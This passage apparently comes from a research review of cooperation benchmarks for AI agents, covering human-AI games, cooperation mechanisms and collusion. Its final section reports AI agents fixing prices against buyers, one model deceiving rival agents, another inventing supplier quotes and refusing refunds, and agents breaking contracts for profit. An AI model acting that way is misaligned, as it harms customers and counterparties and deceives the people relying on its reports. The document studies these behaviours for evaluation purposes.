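Anwar and Georgalos ran their own experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or another participant. They played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8, so a player who looked ahead could gain by cooperating.

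| Partner and chat | People | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated | Estimated share who always defect | Estimated share who always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 54 | 49% | 45% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2, before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2, before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% | 6% | 40% |
| Human, before every round | 54 | about 77% | 69% | 5% | 15% |

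The model cooperated in the first round of about nine games in ten or more under every condition, and almost always when there was no chat. But a single conversation before the game was enough to change how the people played. Recording only the model's first moves would have made the conditions look much alike.

Most people who defected without chat lost points by doing so. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat in that condition, cooperating in the first round and then copying the person's previous move. Games lasted five rounds on average, so always defecting would earn about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, compared with 5 × 30 = 150 for steady cooperation. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. These participants lost points because they misjudged their partner or didn't look ahead.

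Anwar and Georgalos report no sign of a machine penalty once people could talk. If anything, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, but the two groups differed in other ways. Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were students in Lancaster, while those who played without chat or with another person were in Birmingham. Human pairs also had 40 seconds to talk before each round, while human–AI pairs had 120. A difference between two student groups is unlikely to explain a 35-point jump in cooperation, but it could explain 8 points, and by the last three games the gap was no longer statistically significant. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so we can't know whether participants who couldn't talk would have cooperated less with the AI than with a human.

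The estimated strategies suggest a different danger. With a human partner and chat before every round, people's most common strategy was tit-for-tat. With GPT-5.2 under the same rules, it was unconditional cooperation, which would let an agent exploit them. The evidence is limited, because the two strategies differ only after a defection, and fewer than one in six rounds with a chatting AI followed one. The difference in unconditional cooperation also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). An experimenter could test whether people retaliate by having the AI defect deliberately in some rounds.

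Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people keep their promises but carry out only half of their threats to punish. The figures behind this claim combine messages from people with messages from GPT-5.2. When people and the model could talk before every round, about 560 chat turns contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of them. The result is therefore mostly about the model's threats, and there is too little evidence here to say whether people bluff.

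### What people expect of a language model

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied expectations with a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to guess 50 picks 33, one who expects them to guess 33 picks 22, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium. A low guess therefore suggests the player expects careful reasoning from the others.

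The 72 students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and Claude 2. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. But everyone played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, students had played other versions of the game before the comparison. When only those sessions are counted, the drop in the average guess is no longer significant (p = 0.15), and the rise in zeros is borderline (p = 0.07).

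There is even less evidence that people expect *cooperation*. It comes from the written explanations of the 11 students who chose 0, four of whom mentioned cooperation or sharing the prize. The game has a fixed prize, so players can't increase the total by cooperating.

Both models guessed 50, so any lower number would win, including 0. A student who guessed 0 because they wrongly assumed the models reasoned perfectly still won the £3, so a good payoff doesn't show that someone understood their partner. The models are now several generations old, and people's expectations have probably changed since.

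### Acting through a machine

A person can also use an agent to deal with someone else. Affonso notes evidence that people behave more dishonestly when they delegate to AI, which Köbis and colleagues examined in a 2025 study. A seller who would hesitate to lie to a buyer's face, for instance, might tell an agent to "get the best price" and not ask how it did so.

When a person sells through an AI agent, a test that studies only the agent would miss the seller's part in any deception. Researchers could have the same people sell some items in person and others through an agent, then compare what the buyers learned about the items. They should keep the sellers' instructions as well as the agent's messages. These records would show whether the dishonesty came from the seller, who might ask for a lie that the agent refuses to tell, or from the agent, which might hide a cracked frame when asked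 only to get a good price. In the second case, the buyer loses money even though the seller and agent may have cooperated perfectly.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Whether a person and an AI work well together depends on what their result is compared with. Suppose people working alone score 60 on a task, an AI working alone scores 80, and people working with the AI score 72. Working with the AI raised the people's score by 12 points, but the AI scored 8 points higher alone than with them.

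*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this problem in more than 100 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation in the example is 20, the team's g is +0.6 against people alone and −0.4 against the better of people alone and AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis with newer studies.

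| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The first analysis found that teaming up helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. This may be because people sometimes overrule good advice. In the newer analysis, teams did better when people and the AI divided the work, but these studies differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause.

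The newer estimate needs some caution. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Choosing the higher of two measured scores also tends to favor the one raised by chance. If people and AI were equally good and an experiment had 30 independent measurements of each, chance alone would put the higher average about 0.1 standard deviations above their true level. This could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

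The right comparison depends on why a person is on the team. In most of Carroll and colleagues' simulations, two self-play agents made more soup together than any agent made with the simulated person. If soup were the only goal, it would usually be better to leave the person out. But someone designing a robot to help a disabled cook would want to know how the cook does alone, with another person and with the robot. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) comes close to this comparison in Overcooked, giving scores for a person playing alone, a person paired with an expert human, and 25 people paired with four agents. Teams with the expert human averaged 3.25, and only one agent did better (p = 0.045).

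### What to record besides the score

Teams with the same score may divide the effort differently. In one team, for example, one cook may always step aside for the other. Researchers can count how often each partner gives way or repairs mistakes, and ask people how hard they had to work. Siu and colleagues included a question about mental workload for this purpose.

Trust is harder to score because more of it is not always better. People can trust a bad adviser too much or a good one too little. On a questionnaire that asks only "do you trust this agent?", someone who accepts every suggestion would score higher than someone who rejects every suggestion. Researchers should therefore mix some wrong suggestions in with the right ones and measure whether people can tell which to follow.

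Questionnaires are better suited to measuring what it feels like to work with a partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed scales for this with data from 409 people. In one of its three studies, 94 of them played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, so the two agents can be compared with a human partner.

People can't report unfairness they haven't noticed. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people represented by a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as others did. To detect exploitation, a researcher needs each side's payoff and an estimate of what that side would have received under an even split or with a different agent. In repeated games, it also helps to record who defects first and whether the other side can recover its losses.

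Some effects appear only after the partnership ends. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Harrell and Traeger which found that dealing with bots can change how people later treat one another. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their averages don't show long-term effects on people's learning or skills. An experimenter could invite participants back a week later to do the task alone, or pair them with a new human partner straight after the AI and compare them with people who had never worked with it. Without these follow-ups, an agent that makes its user less able or less considerate could get the same score as one that does no harm.

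### Simulated people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with simulated people first. The cooking experiments show that these tests can rank agents in the same order as tests with real people. Strouse and colleagues' agent outperformed its rivals when paired with a model imitating human play, and again when paired with real people. An agent trained on human data also outperformed a self-play agent with both kinds of partner.

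The size of a difference measured in simulation is less reliable. Carroll and colleagues found a large advantage in simulation and a smaller one with people, probably because their imitator couldn't learn its partner's habits. The imitator also sometimes got stuck walking into the other cook until the researchers added a rule to free it. They needed recordings of real play to discover that it was a poor model of people in two of the five kitchens.

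A language model that stands in for a person can hold a conversation and react to events, but it may react to the wrong things. People cooperate more in a repeated game when it is likely to continue. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates, but hardly responded to how likely the game was to continue. They also cite two studies finding that models' strategies vary much less than people's. A test population made of such models would contain too few of the unusual partners who cause trouble.

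Without chat, people in the experiment opened with cooperation in 50–65% of games, while GPT-5.2 did so in 98–100%. If the researchers had replaced their participants with more copies of GPT-5.2, nearly every pair would probably have cooperated from the start. That would have left almost no room for conversation to increase cooperation, and the experiment would have missed its largest effect. A model told to imitate a hesitant student might be a better substitute than one that plays as itself, but we could find that out only by comparing it with students.

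Simulated people are therefore most useful for discarding weak agents before anyone spends money on participants. They can also help find failures, since an agent that ignores a simulated cook's wish for tomato soup will probably ignore a real cook's. To support claims about trust, guilt, exploitation or how people respond to disclosure, a simulation would already have to contain the human reaction that the study is meant to discover.

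## Reputation, mediators and contracts

Someone who runs an online second-hand market can set its rules, but can't choose which AI agents trade there or what their users have told them to do. She might show each agent's past dealings to its next partner, or hold a buyer's money until the item arrives. She cares less about whether a particular model tends to cooperate than about which rules would lead even self-interested agents to cooperate.

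Most cooperation tests keep the rules fixed and compare agents. Tewolde and colleagues also compare rules, by having the same models play the same games under different ones. They argue that training or prompting models to be kinder helps only where developers and users choose to do it, and may not survive the pressure to earn more. They look instead for cooperation mechanisms, changes to a game that make cooperation stable among players who care only about their own payoffs. A mechanism leaves all the original moves available and adds no points from outside. They test four:

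- Repetition: the same players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to how the other treated it.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but see a record of the new partner's earlier rounds, much as buyers check a seller's ratings.
- Mediation: players may hand their move to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. Drivers do something similar when they let a navigation system choose their route.
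- Contracting: players agree beforehand on payments that depend on what each of them does. Flatmates might agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning.

### A contract and a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 could sign a contract that requires anyone who defects alone to give the cooperator 1.5 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
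|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating now strictly dominates defecting, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. Any payment above 1 point has this effect, because in the original game defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, nobody pays.

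Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table gives player A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, because it earns the same if B acts for itself and 1 point more if B delegates too. But this depends on the mediator's plan. If the mediator cooperated even when only one player delegated, the other player could exploit the delegator, and delegating would be no safer than cooperating.

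The mediator also gives a weaker incentive than the signed contract. If A expects B to defect, A gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium under the signed contract, although both players could refuse to sign.

### Six models under four mechanisms

*CoopEval* tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If they match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The pair does best if both pick 5, but a player who picks 4 against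 a 5 gets 6 points. If both players keep undercutting each other, they end up at 2.

Every combination of models played every game three times under each mechanism, except in the reputation games, where the partners had to vary. The models were told to maximise their own points in every game, and they made more than 50,000 decisions in total. For mediation and contracting, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players then voted for all the proposals they approved of. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

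Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, each mechanism allows selfish players to reach the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player gains by departing from its strategy at any point, even after an unexpected move. Players would therefore have reason to carry out any threats they make.

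The proofs use versions of grim trigger in which players punish any deviation by returning to the original equilibrium. For the simpler of two reputation designs, and for players who see only a limited number of past rounds, the researchers prove a weaker result, an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the experiments, players saw only the last three rounds.

The table shows rescaled welfare, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues publish. The last column shows welfare after replicator dynamics have shifted the population towards models that earn higher payoffs.

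| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
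| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracting has the highest average, but its lead comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Over the other three games, contracting averages 0.78 and mediation 0.77. In the trust game, repetition did better than either. The researchers caution that three runs per combination may be too few for firm conclusions about any one of them, so they rely on the aggregated results.

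Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and welfare falls. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection raises welfare almost to the maximum. These near-perfect scores apply to a market whose users have already abandoned the agents that earn less. An operator who let in all six models in equal numbers should expect a result closer to the average before selection.

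High welfare can also hide a very uneven split. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have had under full cooperation. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, so a few bad contracts may account for it. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude "can sometimes be overly nice" under contracts.

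### Equal guarantees, unequal results

The theorem proves that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. Defecting in every round and rejecting every contract is also an equilibrium under all four mechanisms if everyone does it. The mechanisms may therefore differ in how easily a model can find the cooperative one.

A player who has signed a good contract only needs to compare its own payoffs to decide whether to cooperate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good for a player as keeping the unit, whatever the others did. A group also needs only one good proposal, so a capable model can write the contract for a weaker one. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time.

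Mediation has the same advantage, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. This explains why mediation did worse than contracting in the mixed population but about equally well once selection had reduced the share of weaker models. Repetition is harder because each player has to work out its own strategy and trust its partner to do the same. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and traveller's dilemma, the two games in which repetition did worst.

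In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. This is plausible, but *CoopEval* doesn't test it directly. A researcher could test this by rewriting the same contract in convoluted legal language, or by reducing a partner's record to "reliable" or "unreliable", and checking whether the ranking of the mechanisms changes.

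Tewolde also warns that the study tests only one or two implementations of each mechanism. Contracting and mediation may have succeeded partly because of the voting procedure. Reputation may have done worse because the agents had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour.

Guarantees can also fail in auctions. An auction is strategy-proof if bidders can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in the same strategy-proof auction and found that the guarantee held almost perfectly for one and barely at all for the other. A proof about rational bidders therefore can't replace testing the models that will actually bid.

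### What a good record is worth

Welfare in *CoopEval* was lower under the second reputation design than under the first, at 0.23 compared with 0.32, even though the second gives players more information about a partner's past. It adds the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. In theory, this should help players interpret a defection. An agent that defected in its last round may have cheated an honest partner or punished a cheat, and a player who knows nothing about the agent's partner in that round can't tell which.

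About two thirds of that gap comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of history length and probability of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, and the richer design did better in two of them. These results therefore show that the extra information didn't help, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

The models did not use even the simpler records well. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They cooperated more with partners that had cooperated in that round, but less than with partners that had no record. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies appeared in 58% of the models' reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms. Tewolde suggests that long histories may become clutter.

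An earlier experiment found that extra information did help. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game, in which one agent decides how much to give up and the recipient gets twice that amount. The two never meet again, so generosity can benefit the donor only by affecting how other agents treat it. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs.

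A donor can protect itself by helping only recipients with a good record. This strategy can hold out against agents that never give if

q × b > c

where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the recipient and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. In this game b is twice c, so q must exceed one half. But agents who help everyone do just as well until they become common, and cheats can then live off them. Stable cooperation therefore also requires donors to refuse cheats without damaging their own records, and others can recognise a justified refusal only if they know something about the agent refused.

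Only societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average over the generations, and they did so in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50–54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold will inevitably end in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to locate that threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly, and GPT-4o's agents gave less over time. All three models are now old, but the newer ones in *CoopEval* are not obviously better at using reputation.

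Donors in this experiment saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and one further step back. Cutting this chain to a single step weakened cooperation among Claude's agents and eliminated Gemini's small gains. Vallinder and Hughes had kept the chain short because the models they tried seemed unable to use a full history. Information about earlier partners may therefore help if it fits in a line or two, but not as the nested lists of matches that players see in *CoopEval*. The experiments also differ in that the donor-game agents inherited strategies from successful predecessors and all the agents in a society ran on the same model. Giving the *CoopEval* models the shorter chain would show how much the presentation matters.

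Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This seemed to make Claude's societies somewhat richer, although Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the gain may have been due to chance. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. A market operator who copied this rule because it worked for one model could ruin a market whose agents run on another.

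### Agents told that they are alike

Two copies of a model often make the same choice, which suggests another way to cooperate. Let b be the probability that, if one player in the prisoner's dilemma changes its move, the other makes the same change. Starting from mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation can expect

2 × b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b

which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection if b is above one half. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection can expect b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. That is less than 2 points under the same condition.

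Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because a player's choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose. Causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still earns 1 point more whatever the other player does.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and had them choose a move ten times at each score. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then less at higher scores, falling to zero.

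The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant, such as a test of decision-making, but two were sequences of random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the random scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

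The models' own estimates of their similarity were also generous. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, the models' answers differed so much that scores based on measured agreement produced almost no cooperation, with a rescaled welfare of 0.02. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity themselves, welfare rose to 0.62. A dishonest seller could exploit this by showing a buyer's agent an invented score of 95% and then defecting. Kundu and colleagues therefore warn against using scores that nobody can verify.

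They also place the best versions of the method alongside contracting in the *CoopEval* ranking, and others just above mediation. They call this comparison rough, and it favors the method. Their payoffs come only from the prisoner's dilemma, while the *CoopEval* figures are averages over four games, most of which the models found harder than the prisoner's dilemma. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracting 0.84. Apart from the exam's measured scores, most similarity scores gave a welfare of about 0.4–0.8, which would place even the best version below mediation. Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity was much less effective with more than two players.

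### Who makes the agents keep their word?

In *CoopEval*, a program enforces contracts by tracking every move and transferring the points, and the mediator always does what it announced. One could object that such reliable enforcement already solves most of the problem. Contracts and mediators also scored highest on average, and part of their lead may come from this assumption.

The larger the payment for defecting, the less reliable enforcement has to be. Suppose a lone defector owes 1.5 points but has to pay only with probability q. Cooperation is dominant only if the expected payment, 1.5q, exceeds 1, so the contract must be enforced more than two thirds of the time. Raising the payment to 5 points lowers this threshold to 20%. However, a larger payment also makes a wrongful claim more damaging and gives a dishonest partner more reason to make one.

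*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts with no automatic enforcement. Pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract and then had several simulated weeks to carry it out, while prices changed and food spoiled. The agents broke their contracts in 16–90% of episodes, often for extra profit. Making the contracts easier to satisfy didn't stop them, so inability to comply is a poor explanation for the breaches.

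The same agents broke their contracts in only 2.8–13.1% of episodes when the prompt told them not to or gave them institutional incentives to comply, though they also earned significantly less. This supports the objection, because signing a contract did little by itself to make agents comply, but it also suggests that fairly ordinary measures can help. Sajja and colleagues also found that in one very uncertain environment, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that would benefit both sides.

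Punishing the agent itself is often pointless. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that developers typically create an LLM agent for a single task and then discard it. A fine or a ban therefore has to reach the person or company behind the agent, so the market needs a way to identify them.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, argue that promises between such agents are not binding without an external authority. They tested agents in a board game where each player needs coloured chips that the other holds. A player can promise to pay for a partner's later move and then refuse. In some versions, the players could first negotiate a contract, which either a program or another language model then enforced. These contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

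Agents can therefore write useful terms for themselves, including in plain English. But Wyse and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether an agreement covered a move on a small board, where everyone could see what had happened. A judge in the bicycle market might have to decide whether a seller's agent knew about the cracked frame.

Repetition and reputation don't need anyone to collect payments, but both need agents to keep the same identity, since a cheat that can return under a new name avoids the consequences. Reputation also needs truthful records. The comparison therefore still has value despite the objection. Marketplaces already hold payments and settle disputes, and their operators can use *CoopEval* to estimate what agents would do when enforcement works. It doesn't estimate what they would do when enforcement works only some of the time, but researchers could measure this by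 making the program fail to collect a set share of the payments.

### Mechanism cards

AI companies often publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes a similar "mechanism card" for each set of rules. It would record what the mechanism needs in order to work, what theory guarantees, which version researchers tested, how well it performed and what safety failures they saw. A card for contracting in *CoopEval* might look like this:

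| Entry | Contracting |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Someone who sees every move and can transfer payments, and a signature from every player |
| Guarantee | A cooperative equilibrium exists, but so does one in which everyone refuses to sign and defects |
| Version tested | Players propose contracts and vote, and each contract sets one payment per action |
| Performance | Average welfare of 0.80, ranging from 0.71 to 0.88 across four games, with three runs per combination |
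| Observed failures | Claude averaged less in the public goods game than if nobody had contributed |

A market operator could see from the first row whether she could use the mechanism. The last row is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *CoopEval* counts only the players' payoffs, so if two bicycle buyers signed a contract not to bid against each other, the card would show it as a success.

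## Cooperation that harms outsiders

Sellers can make a pact against buyers, just as the two bicycle buyers could against sellers. Suppose two shops sell the same umbrella, which costs them 1 to supply. Of the ten people who want one, seven would pay up to 4 and three up to 2.5. Each shop charges either 2 or 3. Buyers choose the cheaper shop, and the shops split the sales if their prices match. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

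| Prices | Umbrellas sold | Shops' profits | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 10 | 5, 5 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| One charges 2, the other 3 | 10 | 10, 0 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| Both charge 3 | 7 | 7, 7 | 7 | 21 |

When both shops raise their price from 2 to 3, they earn 4 more in total, but the buyers lose 8.5. Seven buyers each pay 1 more to the shops. The other three stop buying, so they lose 0.5 each, and the shops lose 1 of profit on each lost sale.

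For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each shop earns more by charging 2, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both charge 3 than if they both charge 2. A benchmark that counted only the shops would treat 3 as the cooperative price and give the pair a perfect score for charging it, although this is the worst outcome in the table for everyone taken together. If the game is repeated, the threat of a price war can keep the price at 3 when the chance of another round is at least (10 − 7)/(10 − 5), or 60%.

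### Who is left out

Collusion is cooperation among some parties that benefits them at the expense of others. Whether an act counts as collusion therefore depends on whom the observer includes in the group. For example, two shops that work together against their customers are cooperating if the group is only the shops, but are serving themselves at the group's expense if it includes the customers.

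Calling something collusion in this sense does not show that it is wrong. In the Concordia contest, workers who went on strike together could raise their pay at their employer's expense, and the organisers treated this as cooperation. Many people would agree but still object to the umbrella shops. Leaving the employer or the customers out of a benchmark's score doesn't avoid this judgement, because it gives their interests no weight.

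Few benchmarks measure collusion. A survey from about 2025 found 32 papers that tested several language-model agents together. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and 5 measured collusion. All five used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, where some players secretly work together against the rest. Players in these games are supposed to deceive each other, so a high score shows that a model can collude but is little evidence that it would do so when running a shop.

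The survey probably missed some relevant work. Its author searched for papers containing words such as "evaluation" or "benchmark", which economists who study price-fixing may not use. The five collusion papers in the survey did not include a 2024 experiment on pricing agents.

### Pricing agents that cannot talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, wrote notes for its next turn, and then chose a price. The agents could not message each other, and neither knew that its competitor was a machine. The researchers instructed them to maximise the user's long-run profit and did not suggest colluding or punishing a rival.

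The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One included a warning against actions that undermine profit, and the other included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive baseline, which was the single-period Nash equilibrium. Prices were considerably higher under the first version, where the firms' joint profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn.

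The study's demand formula also makes it possible to calculate what such prices cost buyers. When both firms charge p, the buyers' total gain is

100 × 0.25 × ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25))

| | Competitive equilibrium | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price (cost is 1) | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold | 94 | 73 |
| Joint profit | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Buyers' total gain | 71.5 | 32.7 |

Moving from competition to monopoly would give the firms about 23 more and cost the buyers about 39. As with the umbrellas, the buyers lose more than the firms gain because some people stop buying.

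To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. When the researchers reset the runs to early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had originally. This is good evidence that trying to avoid a price war can lead an agent to set higher prices, but since fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned one, it may not be the main reason prices stay high in an ordinary run.

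The agents also responded to each other much like tit-for-tat players. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several periods, by less each time, and it responded to increases in the same way. Repeated-game benchmarks usually treat this combination of reciprocity and forgiveness as a sign of a good partner. In this market, it was consistent with a strategy for keeping prices high.

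The August 2026 version of the study reports that the results from GPT-4, now an old model, also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They also held when demand was noisy and when the firms used different pricing algorithms. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions, where it benefits the bidders at the seller's expense.

Other experiments have found forms of collusion besides two sellers charging the same high price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language-model firms divided a market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. It also cites work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. In both cases, an evaluator who searched the agents' messages would find no agreement, so evaluators also have to measure the effects on buyers.

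Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's Xianyu, China's largest second-hand trading platform. These examples do not show that the companies' prices are collusive, but they make the experiment relevant to real firms.

### Price pacts between vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena gives agents more ways to interact. It is the competitive version of a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs created both versions and judges agents by how much money they have at the end.

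*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) describes five Arena runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 recognised that this was collusion. Before going ahead with one pact, it wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant."

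Five runs are too few to conclude that GPT-5.5 would never join a cartel, and it had joined some in earlier runs. The setting also encourages ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, describes a version of the setting whose instructions threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. The results are evidence of what models do under such pressure, and milder instructions might produce fewer cartels.

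Better behaviour can also lower a model's score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than its predecessors did and earned less. Someone who saw only the final balances would think the model had become worse. The drop in earnings may have other causes, though, and misconduct is not always the most profitable strategy. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 without inventing supplier quotes or refusing refunds, as Opus 4.7 did.

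In a harder case from a July run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to agree not to sell for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

If only the sellers count, Sol cooperated by proposing the price floor and defected by undercutting it. Counting the buyers too does not simply reverse those labels. Price-cutting normally protects buyers from a cartel, but Sol's cut of one cent did very little for them. Suppose the price would have been $1.80 without the agreement. Sol deceived its competitors, but its customers still paid 34 cents more than that, instead of the 35 cents the agreement would have added.

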